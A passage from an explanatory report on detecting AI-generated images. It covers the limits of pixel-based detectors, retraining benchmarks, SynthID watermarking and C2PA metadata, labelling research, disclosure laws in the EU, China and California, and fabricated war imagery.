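The formula can also be inverted to show roughly how far away the limit is. A detector's AUC implies that TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)). The winner of the NTIRE 2026 challenge had an AUC of 0.9974 on unprocessed images, so the TV between the challenge's real and generated images was at least 0.93. On processed images, its AUC was 0.9723, which implies a TV of at least 0.76. These TV values include any accidental differences between the two sets of images as well as the generators' traces. Still, the generators in the challenge were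 evidently a long way from matching its real images.

On the other hand, we can't infer anything about TV from a detector's failure, because the detector may have learned the wrong thing. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026. The published CNNDetect was 52.8% accurate, close to guessing. Retraining it on a small part of the same dataset raised its accuracy to 84.8%, although the images, and therefore TV, had not changed.

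The formula can also overstate how well a detector can perform. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which is about text, points out that the calculation assumes one known distribution for each class. Real images come from phones, scanners, old cameras and screenshots, in unknown proportions. Keeping the false positive rate low for each of these sources is harder than the task the formula describes.

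### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a generator can fool people without matching real images pixel by pixel. If every image from a generator contained some relation between pixels that no camera produces, the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images would be 1, even if nobody could see the difference. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image contains three million colour values, which leaves a lot of room for such differences. *The Unwinnable Arms Race* makes a similar point, but adds that detectors need more training examples to learn to separate real from generated images reliably when the images are larger.

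*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) goes further and argues that a gap between real and generated images will always remain, so they can always be told apart. This conclusion depends on a hypothesis about generators, and the gap may still be too small to be useful. With a total variation distance of 0.02, the best possible detector would be right 51% of the time.

Developers also have little reason to remove invisible traces, because they train generators to produce attractive images that follow the prompt. But they sometimes weaken traces anyway. StyleGAN3's designers tried to suppress spectral copies to improve its images, and developers commonly train latent decoders partly against a discriminator, as in a GAN. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that future designs may eliminate the traces that detectors use today, so no detector can be guaranteed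 to work on all future generators. Developers' incentives could also change if, for example, customers began to pay for images that pass detectors.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that several samples from one source provide more evidence than a single sample. They prove that if the TV for a single sample is above zero, the TV between groups of samples approaches 1 exponentially as the groups grow. In the example with a TV of 0.3, the chance that five images from one source all fall into the ambiguous 70% is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The best possible accuracy therefore rises from 65% for one image to about 92% for five and 99% for ten.

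Most cases are less favourable, because generated images usually contain the same patterns as photographs and differ only in how often those patterns occur. In general, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the total variation distance (TV) quadruples the number. The samples must also be independent and come from the same source, so the reply is useful for judging whether an account posts generated pictures, but not for judging a single photograph of an explosion from an unknown source.

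Sadasivan and colleagues note one more way round the limit. A watermark deliberately makes a generator's output different from human work, which raises TV.

### Detectors that nobody updates

Detectors that are not retrained have fallen behind. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, ran published detectors on about 21,700 images from X. Half were classified as AI-generated with the help of users' fact-checking notes, and half were real photographs with misleading captions. RINE, which uses CLIP features, detected 74.7% of the generated images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. The share of real photographs it wrongly flagged stayed close to 31%, so by the end it was only slightly more likely to flag a generated image than a real one. Detection by Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 fell less, from 82.2% to 62.2%, with a similar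 false positive rate.

The 15 published detectors that Ding and colleagues tested mostly no longer worked. Their accuracies ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, and the best average precision was 0.592, not much better than guessing, so a different threshold would not have made them reliable. Ren and colleagues similarly found that published detectors caught few images from recent commercial generators.

The decline can be much slower for a newer detector. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested a detector called FOX on 33 generators. Its average AUC was 0.961 over all of them and 0.934 over the 14 released after December 2024, which included GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v7. Four other detectors trained on the same images scored between 0.825 and 0.888 on those 14.

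### Adding generators in order of release

Tests on unseen generators usually ignore release dates, so researchers may train a detector on recent generators and test it on older ones. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), Epstein, Jain and colleagues at the software company Adobe used a more realistic order. They arranged 14 generators by release date, from June 2020 to March 2023, and added them one at a time to the training data of a ResNet-50. After each addition, they tested the network on the generators released later.

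The network's AUC on the next generator was at least 0.98 in most cases, including Stable Diffusion and several versions of Midjourney. Its threshold was less reliable. The network's scores separated GLIDE images from real ones perfectly, but its threshold caught only 15% of the GLIDE images. Recall was also fairly low on Adobe's own Firefly, even after training on all 13 earlier generators. Once a generator had been added to the training data, the network caught at least 96% of that generator's images without getting worse at detecting older ones. However, the test images were easier to detect because they had not gone through the compression and resizing typical of online sharing.

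Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, turned this idea into a public benchmark with more generators and harder conditions. They ordered 36 generators by release date, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of Flux in August 2024, and divided them into nine groups of four. A detector is trained on the first group and tested on the second, then trained on the first two and tested on the third, and so on, for eight tests on generators newer than those in its training data. The researchers also compress, blur, resize and crop the test images to imitate the effects of sharing.

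The table shows the averages over the eight tests for two large encoders. Each was either frozen or trained in full.

| Encoder | Training | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Frozen | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| CLIP | Full | 0.920 | 85.3% |
| DINOv2 | Frozen | 0.885 | 79.3% |
| DINOv2 | Full | 0.942 | 84.1% |

Full training worked better here, whereas Ojha and colleagues found that freezing CLIP helped when all the generated training images came from ProGAN. The greater variety of generators in the training data here probably explains the difference.

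The averages hide two drops. A small one came with the group that included GLIDE and Latent Diffusion, and a larger one came two groups later, with DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that related generators leave similar traces, so regular retraining usually prepares a detector for the next generator. The danger comes when a completely new design first appears. This is awkward for anyone running a detector, because a new design that makes much better pictures is likely to attract many users quickly.

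On average, retraining kept these detectors useful but did not make them reliable. An accuracy of 85% on equal numbers of real and generated images means about one mistake in seven. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) later adopted the same benchmark because of its realistic order, but the benchmark's newest generators are now more than two years old.

The *AIGI-26* experiment covers newer generators and shows that retraining can work with little data. Ding and colleagues used 12,660 images, half of them real and half generated, with about 240 from each generator. Besides improving CNNDetect, retraining raised AIDE's accuracy from 49.7% to 87.1%, and the researchers' own small detector, MAFDNet, reached 88.5%. These gains carried over poorly to DailyBench, another 2026 benchmark, where the retrained CNNDetect was 66.1% accurate and MAFDNet 69.8%. CNNDetect still identified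 83.5% of DailyBench's generated images, but it also labelled 51.2% of the real ones as generated. A detector can thus keep up with new generators and still fail because the real images it was trained on don't resemble those it later has to classify.

### Adapting from a few examples

Collecting even a few hundred images can take time, so some researchers try to update detectors with far fewer. Jiaan Wang, Sirui Liu and colleagues argue in *Fleet* that no fixed set of traces will work for all future generators and that detectors should adapt continuously. They first train their detector, also called Fleet, on the AIGIBench training set, whose generated images come from two older generators. Fleet spreads the evidence from each image over eight channels, some of which learn to respond mainly to real images and others mainly to generated ones.

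Images from a new generator often activate Fleet's channels for real images. To correct this, the team adjusts Fleet using up to ten of the new generator's images, so that such images activate the other channels instead. The adjustment also uses 1,000 of the original training images so that Fleet doesn't lose what it learned from them.

The table shows recall by release year for the generators in the team's Treasure benchmark. PLM, Zhou and colleagues' detector that scrambles brightness values, and FreqNet, which uses frequency patterns, received no examples from the new generators.

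| Generator | Year | PLM | FreqNet | Fleet after ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 96.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Midjourney v6 | 2023 | 97.2% | 67.0% | 92.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 95.7% | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | 99.0% | 84.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 99.5% | 63.3% | 87.2% |
| Midjourney v7 | 2025 | 0.3% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 2025 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 73.1% |
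| Imagen 4 | 2025 | 0.1% | 67.7% | 91.3% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | 0.0% | 57.6% | 80.1% |

Adaptation worked in several cases where the other detectors failed. On Seedream 4.0, ten examples raised recall from 20.4% to 73.1%. Across all 64 generators, Fleet's average recall was 76.1% with one example and 88.2% with ten, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of real images. But Fleet still missed nearly half of Midjourney v7's images, and on Nano Banana Pro it reached 80.1% recall but wrongly flagged 21% of real images.

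Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples rather than from Fleet's channels. In a comparison on eight generators, an ordinary DINOv3 detector that was given the same examples and shown old images again was 91.4% accurate, compared with 93.3% for Fleet. Operators could therefore use a simpler method.

The results by year are weaker evidence that newer generators are harder to detect. PLM caught either nearly all or almost none of the images from most generators. It caught 97.2% of the images from Midjourney v6 but 0.1% of those from v6.1, a minor update. For FLUX.1-dev, it caught 99.0% of the images in AIGIBench but 0.1% of those in Treasure. Differences in how the files were saved or compressed are a likely explanation. Ding and colleagues saved every image in *AIGI-26* as a JPEG, and the published version of PLM caught only 0.1% of the generated images.

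The ten examples used to adapt Fleet came from the same collection as the test images, so it may have learned to recognize how those files were processed as well as the traces left by the generator. Its gain on reposted copies might be smaller if it were adapted with original files.

Fleet stayed accurate on earlier kinds of images after repeated updates. After it had adapted to five generators one after another, its accuracy on images like its original training data had fallen only from 99.98% to 99.78%. Its accuracy on GPT-4o images rose from 88.1% just after it had adapted to that generator to 91.0% after it had adapted to two more.

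### The delay after a release

Training takes up little of the time between a generator's release and an updated detector. Fleet needs about 30 minutes per generator on eight consumer graphics cards. The slowest detector in *AI-GenBench* completed all nine rounds of training in 26 hours on one consumer card. Before training, someone has to notice the new generator and obtain images from it. Afterwards, someone has to check that the updated detector doesn't flag more real photographs than the old one did, then distribute it to users, who have to install it.

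*AI-GenBench* gives a rough idea of how much such a delay harms detection. Its nine groups cover seven and a half years, so each round of retraining corresponds to about ten months on average. In the last test, the newest generator was 16 months newer than anything in the training data. An operator who retrained every month would probably do better than the benchmark's averages, but would still be vulnerable whenever a new design appeared.

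Closed generators make the delay longer. Epstein and colleagues could use DALL-E 2 only through a website, so they gathered images that people had posted on Reddit and cropped off the strip with the visible mark. For Midjourney, they collected images from its Discord server and dated each version by when they collected its images, because the company could change the model without notice. Ding and colleagues saved money by reusing images that other researchers had made with five closed generators. For an unreleased or private generator, there may be no labeled images. Pellegrini and colleagues therefore prefer regular retraining on all known generators to methods that need examples from the new one.

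All these tests use images whose makers were not trying to avoid detection. Published attacks that alter images to avoid detection cut detectors' accuracy sharply, and defences recover only part of the loss. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that the limit for any detector that sees only pixels depends on how closely the altered images can approach real ones, so a better detector design can't raise it.

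## Do watermarks, signed metadata and labels solve the problem?

Watermarks and signed metadata can identify generated images much more reliably than pixel analysis, but only if the generator's operator added a mark and the mark has survived. An image without one may be a photograph or may come from a generator that leaves no mark. Marks can also appear on real photographs that someone has only retouched, and visible labels can lead people to trust pictures they shouldn't.

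### How SynthID hides a mark

Google announced its invisible watermark, SynthID, in 2023 and had put it on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the watermark works. Its test results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to other companies.

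The system consists of two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder gives any image a score for whether it contains such changes. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

E[ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1)], subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is an image, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and τ a random alteration, such as cropping or compression. The loss ℓ is high if the decoder fails to detect the watermark in an altered marked image (correct answer +1) or detects one in an altered unmarked image (correct answer −1). E averages over many images and alterations. The condition keeps the visible difference *d* between an image and its marked copy below the limit ε.

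A higher limit allows a stronger mark, which survives more processing but is easier to see. Pictures with few colours or little detail leave less room to hide a mark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists very simple or abstract content as a common reason for an unclear result.

SynthID can also carry a message, such as a code for the company whose generator made the image. SynthID-O fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. Gowal and colleagues tested whether people could see the mark by having raters look for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without it. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the eight watermarks they compared.

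Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any generator. Other methods add the watermark during generation. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, while Meta's Stable Signature changes the generator so that all its images contain the mark.

### How many bits must match?

The simplest test for a watermark compares hidden bits. The operator chooses a secret string of *n* bits and hides it in every image. To check an image, the decoder reads *n* bits from it and counts how many match the secret string. The decoder also reads bits from an unmarked image, but each of those should match only by chance, like a coin landing heads. The probability that at least *k* of them match is

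P = (1/2ⁿ) ∑ C(*n*, *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* bits out of *n*. The table gives the results for a 32-bit string.

| Matching bits required | Chance that an unmarked image passes |
|---|---|
| 24 of 32 | 1 in 286 |
| 26 of 32 | 1 in 3,738 |
| 27 of 32 | 1 in 17,700 |
| 28 of 32 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 32 of 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |

An operator who accepts at most one false positive in 10,000 must require 27 matching bits from a 32-bit watermark, so the mark is still detectable after processing has flipped five bits. A 48-bit watermark needs 38 matches, which leaves room for ten errors. Longer watermarks tolerate more damage at the same false positive rate but are harder to hide.

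This calculation gives watermarks an advantage over most detectors, because the operator can estimate the false positive rate without collecting photographs. However, Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits a decoder reads from unmarked images usually don't behave like fair coin flips. They therefore train SynthID to produce a separate detection score and set its threshold using images known to be unmarked. For a new image, they calculate

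*p* = (1 + number of unmarked images with at least as high a score) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is now the number of unmarked images. If four out of 9,999 score at least as high as the new image, *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Flagging only images with *p* at or below 0.001 keeps the false positive rate to 0.1%, provided the images people check resemble those used to set the threshold. A second set of images, all marked, allows a similar test in the other direction, and the tool can decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

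Even a 0.1% false positive rate may be too high for a public service. Google receives a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*. If 900,000 of those were for unmarked files, that rate would produce 900 false alarms a day. Google may well use a stricter threshold than the one in its published tests.

### How well do watermarks survive?

Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 ways, including rotation, added noise, compression and overlaid text. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked images after alterations of random strength and 99.72% after the strongest ones. The next best watermark, WAM, detected 90.6% and 83.4%. In the hardest test, which combined several alterations at full strength, SynthID-O detected 98.1% and WAM 56.0%.

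The comparison with other watermarks may favor SynthID, because its developers chose the alterations and designed it to withstand common ones. StegaStamp, for example, detected nearly every image after noise or compression but only about a quarter after changes such as rotation and flipping. Still, SynthID-O's results are far better than any pixel-based detector's on processed images. The winner of the NTIRE 2026 challenge would detect roughly 65% of processed generated images at a 1% false positive rate, if its scores followed bell curves. The two tests used different images and alterations, so the gap is approximate.

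Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared pixel-based detectors with watermarks in *AI-generated Image Detection*, which later appeared at a 2026 workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR. They built four datasets of real images and images generated from their captions. They then tested five detectors, two of them commercial, and four watermarks on unaltered images, after eight common kinds of processing, and under three kinds of deliberate attack. Watermarks did better in every setting, and their results depended much less on the type of image.

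The training even favoured the pixel-based detectors. The three academic ones learned from 20,000 images from the same dataset as each test, while the watermark networks that needed training used separate photographs. But the pixel-based detectors were old designs, and newer ones with better encoders might have narrowed the gap. More importantly, every generated image in the watermark tests had a watermark. The study therefore supports Guo and colleagues' recommendation to prefer watermarks when both methods are available, but it does not measure how often both are available.

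Smoothed StegaStamp, the most robust of the four watermarks, was also faster to check, at about 7 milliseconds per image compared with 324 for DE-FAKE, the best pixel-based detector. Checking for Tree-Ring took more than two seconds because it requires running the diffusion process in reverse.

Watermarks survive ordinary processing more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, an attacker who could repeatedly query a detector fooled DE-FAKE without visibly damaging the image, whereas fooling the watermark detectors noticeably degraded it. Attackers with full access to a watermark's decoder can succeed with much smaller changes. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make removal and forgery as difficult and expensive as possible. A watermark is therefore good evidence in cases of careless or casual deception, but weaker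 evidence when the attacker is capable.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata records where an image came from in the file itself, instead of hiding a signal in the pixels. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Users usually see these records under the name Content Credentials. They work as follows:

1. A camera or generator makes an image and writes a record, or manifest, which can state the device or program, the time, and whether AI made the picture.
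2. The software calculates a hash of the image data and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any of the data changes.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. An attached certificate names the key's owner and contains a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to create one.
4. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest with its own hash and signature. The earlier manifest stays in the file as part of the image's history.
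5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether an organisation on its list of trusted authorities issued the certificate. It then shows the record to the viewer.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed a record and that the image data have not changed since. It doesn't prove that the record is true. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated image, and a genuine, signed photograph of an old flood can appear with a caption about a new one. The signer's equipment can also have flaws. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign a picture it had not taken.

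Metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips it by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata. Even if a platform keeps the manifest, compressing the image changes its data, so the manifest's hash no longer matches unless the platform signs a new manifest.

Signed metadata is hard to forge without a trusted key, and it can hold far more detail than a watermark. The two can support each other if the watermark carries an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the metadata. The image's history is then still available after a platform removes the metadata from the file.

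### Images without a mark

When a watermark survives, fact-checkers can identify an AI-generated image without relying on misshapen hands or uncertain detector scores, as they did in two recent cases. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID mark in a widely shared picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). In September, a SynthID mark showed that a picture of the British home secretary in a keffiyeh came from OpenAI's tools, as Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports.

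The second case was possible because other companies have adopted Google's watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow. Other companies have their own marks and tools, so someone with a suspect picture may have to try several. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, describes a checker from Meta, whose mark may not survive heavy cropping, and one from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for images made with its own products.

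Open models are a bigger problem for watermarking. When the watermark is added in a separate step after generation, anyone running the model on their own computer can leave that step out. Building the watermark into the model makes it harder to avoid, but users can still retrain the model to remove it or choose one of the thousands of models that never had one.

Finding no mark is weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 images are generated, and 40 of those contain a mark that the checker can read. A perfect checker flags those 40 and leaves 960 images, of which 60 are generated. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is generated only from 10% to about 6%. If more generators added marks, finding none would be stronger evidence, but people who want to deceive have a reason to choose a generator that doesn't add them.

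### Marks reported on real images

A checker can also report a mark on a photograph that seems to be real. The worst-documented step may be the interface between the watermark decoder and the user. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) used Google's Gemini chatbot to check a doctored White House picture of a person crying. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had altered the picture, but its third answer was that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* contradictory answers about one video file in the same chat. A decoder should give the same file the same score every time, so the chatbot probably caused at least some of these errors by confusing or misreporting results.

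The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labelled five apparently real images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images said they weren't. Full Fact published its investigation on 21 October, two weeks after Google opened its detector website to the public, and Google updated the detector afterwards.

The detector may have found a mark where there was none, which would be a false positive. Or someone may have used an AI tool to retouch a real photograph, which added the mark, in which case the detector was right but its wording was easy to misread. The politicians' denials can't settle this, because the person who posts a picture may not know what a photographer, an assistant or a phone did to it. The update doesn't settle it either, since it could have corrected a threshold or a misleading message.

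If the fault was in the decoder, Google could fix it for old images as well as new ones. Gowal and colleagues explain that Google can change the decoder and its threshold at any time, but a flaw in the encoder remains in every image already marked. The five cases also aren't enough to calculate the false positive rate, which depends on how many unmarked images the detector handled correctly.

### What does "edited with AI" mean?

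The label "Made or edited with AI" covers everything from an invented event to a brightened sky. It doesn't show whether AI generated the whole image or only modified it, which is usually the most important distinction for someone checking the news.

For example, John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), posted a photograph of a press event that Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* compared with agency photographs of the same event. The scene was very similar, but in Swinney's version the billboard was brighter and its writing was garbled. The party said that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real", but did not directly say whether it had used AI. Calling the picture fake would be misleading because the event happened, but the garbled writing means that the picture is not a faithful record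 of the billboard.

Such cases are common because many phones apply neural networks to photographs by default. If "edited with AI" includes this processing, the label applies to a large share of ordinary photographs, and viewers learn almost nothing from it. A label limited to edits that the user requested can miss an automatic zoom that invents detail.

A more useful report would identify what changed and where. Google reports in *SynthID Detector* that the tool can highlight the parts of a file most likely to have a watermark. This may help with local edits, but Google warns on its help page that very small edits may not leave a detectable mark. Content Credentials can go further by listing the edits, as long as every program used recorded them. A viewer could then tell whether someone had brightened a billboard or added a person.

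### How labels affect what people believe

Visible labels bring this information to people who would never check a file themselves. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Participants judged claims shown with generated or human-made images, and some participants saw labels on the generated ones. The labels reduced belief in false claims shown with generated images, as intended, but they also reduced belief in true claims shown with such images. Participants who saw labels also found false claims with unlabelled, human-made images more credible than participants who saw no labels did.

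This last effect is a serious drawback because a real photograph with a false caption never gets an AI label, however well the labelling works. People seem to have taken a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, when at most it suggested that the picture was not AI-generated. In practice, a missing label is weak evidence even of that, since many generated images have no mark for a platform to read.

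Experiments with text also suggest that people treat "AI-generated" as a warning about accuracy. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports results from nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. The label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, though its effect was a third as large as that of a label reading "false". Participants assumed AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. If people read image labels the same way, a label on a lightly retouched photograph could make them doubt a real event.

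Labels work best for telling people how an image was made. Platforms that want to reduce belief in false claims need a separate label for misleading content, and someone has to check the claim before applying that label.

### What the law now requires

The EU, China and California all require large providers to mark generated images, but they assign different duties to platforms and users.

| Place | Start date | Main duties for images |
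|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Providers add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for them |
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Providers add machine-readable marks; professional users disclose realistic fakes |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Large providers add hidden marks, offer visible ones and supply a free checker |

China's rules give platforms the largest role. A platform must check a file's metadata for the hidden label and tell viewers if it finds one. If it finds none, but the uploader says the image is generated or the platform detects signs of generation, it must add a more cautious label. The rules encourage providers to use watermarks but don't require them, so hidden labels may be as easy to strip as other metadata.

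Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks that are effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. EU legislators agreed to give generators already on the market extra time to add them. The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, such as brightening a photograph, or that don't substantially change the original, but the Act doesn't specify where a substantial change begins. Anyone using AI professionally must also disclose images that falsely appear to show real people, places or events, with lighter duties for art and satire. Private individuals posting for personal reasons don't have to disclose them.

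California's law covers generators with more than one million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Their providers must offer a free checker, but it only has to recognise content from the provider's own generator, as the bill text published by Sidley, another law firm, shows. The law therefore encourages companies to build separate tools, which make checking an image laborious.

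California will impose more duties from 1 January 2027, when large online platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data that follows an established standard, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. The National Law Review describes these as social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. The law also covers websites that offer generators for download, which could reduce the supply of open models that don't mark their images but can't affect copies people already have. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let users record a photograph's origin when they take it.

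## How are fabricated images used to mislead, and how much do they matter?

Real photographs with false captions are still a more common kind of misinformation than generated images. But generated images have become common since 2023, and on X they are more likely to go viral than miscaptioned photographs. Their effect on what people believe is much less clear. They may matter most when they imitate evidence that used to be hard to fake, such as satellite pictures and laboratory results.

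### What the images are for

Many generated images pass as evidence of an event. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects findings from more than 70 fact-checking organisations. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) includes a generated picture of a wrecked street, where people blamed the damage on migrants celebrating a football victory. Such a picture misleads only viewers who think it is a photograph, so it loses its value as evidence once they learn it was generated.

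Other images put a real person in a false scene. In June 2026, one showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, copying a pose of Adolf Hitler. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes pictures from March 2026 of Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes. These images attack someone's reputation, and the impression may last even after viewers learn the scene never happened.

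Some images influence people who don't take them literally. In Indonesia's 2024 election, AI-made cartoon avatars made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, seem likeable, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. A detector doesn't help in such cases because viewers already know that a cartoon isn't a photograph.

People make many fabricated images simply to earn money. During the 2026 World Cup, people made and monetised sexualised images and videos of women in the stadiums. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of more than 100 Facebook pages that posted generated images. The pages had large followings, and the comments suggested that many users didn't know where the images came from. People also profit from generated war footage. In March 2026, X began suspending accounts from its revenue-sharing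 scheme, for 90 days or permanently, if they posted such footage without saying it was AI-generated (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026).

The same image can serve several purposes. Someone may make a picture of a burning city to earn clicks, and a supporter of one side may then share it as proof.

### A fake satellite picture from the Iran war

In an early case of false evidence, a generated picture that supposedly showed black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter in May 2023. US share prices dipped for a few minutes, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The claim was easy to check because the Pentagon stands beside busy roads, and anyone nearby could see that nothing had happened.

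A fake from the war in Iran was harder to check. The United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. *Fake image of destroyed early warning AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar* (Lead Stories, 2026) reports that the same day, the Tehran Times relayed on X a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that they had completely destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. In a separate post, the newspaper, which has links to the Iranian state, shared two satellite images that supposedly showed the radar before and after the strike. The German broadcaster DW reports that the post with the images had more than 950,000 views. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) puts the total in the millions as the image spread in several languages.

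DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025 of a US naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. The "after" image was an AI-edited version of the same picture with damage added. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* points out that it contained buildings at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" image. Google's checker also found a SynthID watermark, and Chopra reports that cars stood in identical positions in the fake and the year-old original.

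Showing that the image was fake did not settle whether Iran had hit the radar. On 3 March, Lead Stories found no confirmation from US or Qatari officials or in new satellite pictures. But AAP cites reports that two missiles had struck Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. Genuine satellite images also showed damage to the base in Bahrain, including to a white dome that appears in the fake. The fake was probably easier to believe because Iran really had struck American bases.

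Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* describes a similar case. The buildings in the picture didn't match satellite images of any US base the fact-checkers examined, and the file contained a SynthID watermark. The picture was fake, but a drone attack in Kuwait on 1 March had killed six US service personnel. In both cases, the fact-checkers relied on satellite images and a watermark, so they didn't need a pixel-based detector.

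These were two of many. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in two weeks (Thompson, 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*).

### How common are they?

Generated images were rare in misinformation until 2023. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour and colleagues, mostly at Google, had 83 people annotate 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023. The annotators accepted each fact-checker's findings and recorded what kind of media, if any, the false claim relied on. About 80% of recent claims relied on media, and more than 60% of those involved video.

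The study distinguishes three main ways images mislead. A context manipulation pairs a false description with a picture that is often genuine and unaltered. A text-based image contains a false written statement, and its other content doesn't matter. A content manipulation changes or invents what the picture shows, with or without AI. Context manipulations were the most common throughout, and content manipulations the least.

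Until early 2023, AI images, including partly generated ones, were a tiny share even of content manipulations. By that November, they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Part of this rise may reflect what fact-checkers chose to cover. The average number of fact checks per AI image jumped in early 2023, around the time an AI image of the Pope in a puffer jacket went viral, and later fell back to about the level for ordinary photo edits. Dufour and colleagues counted each image only once, which corrects for several organisations checking the same picture but not for fact-checkers looking harder for AI images than for other fakes.

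Miscaptioning a photograph requires no editing, which helps explain why it is so common. In most cases in *AMMeBa*, the false description appeared on the image itself, so anyone who shared the image also shared the description.

A later study of posts on X also found far more miscaptioned images than AI-generated ones. Chrysidis and colleagues analysed posts that users marked as misleading between January 2021 and January 2026 in Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Of 66,135 pairs of a note and an image post, 60.2% involved real images in a misleading context, 23.3% edited images and 16.3% AI-generated ones. They sorted the posts with keywords and a vision-language model, and manual checks of a sample confirmed at least 91% of the labels in each image category.

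These shares are averages over five years, but the number of generated images in the collection grew quickly, from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. Community Notes also expanded, which may account for some of the increase.

EDMO's monthly counts are more recent but don't separate still images from other media. The table shows how many of its members' fact checks concerned content created or altered with AI. The October figures come from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025), and the December figures from an earlier EDMO brief (2026).

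| Month | Fact checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The share has fluctuated, reaching 20% in January 2026 and falling to about 11% in May. The number of AI cases was the same in June as in October, and June's share was higher only because the network published fewer fact checks that month.

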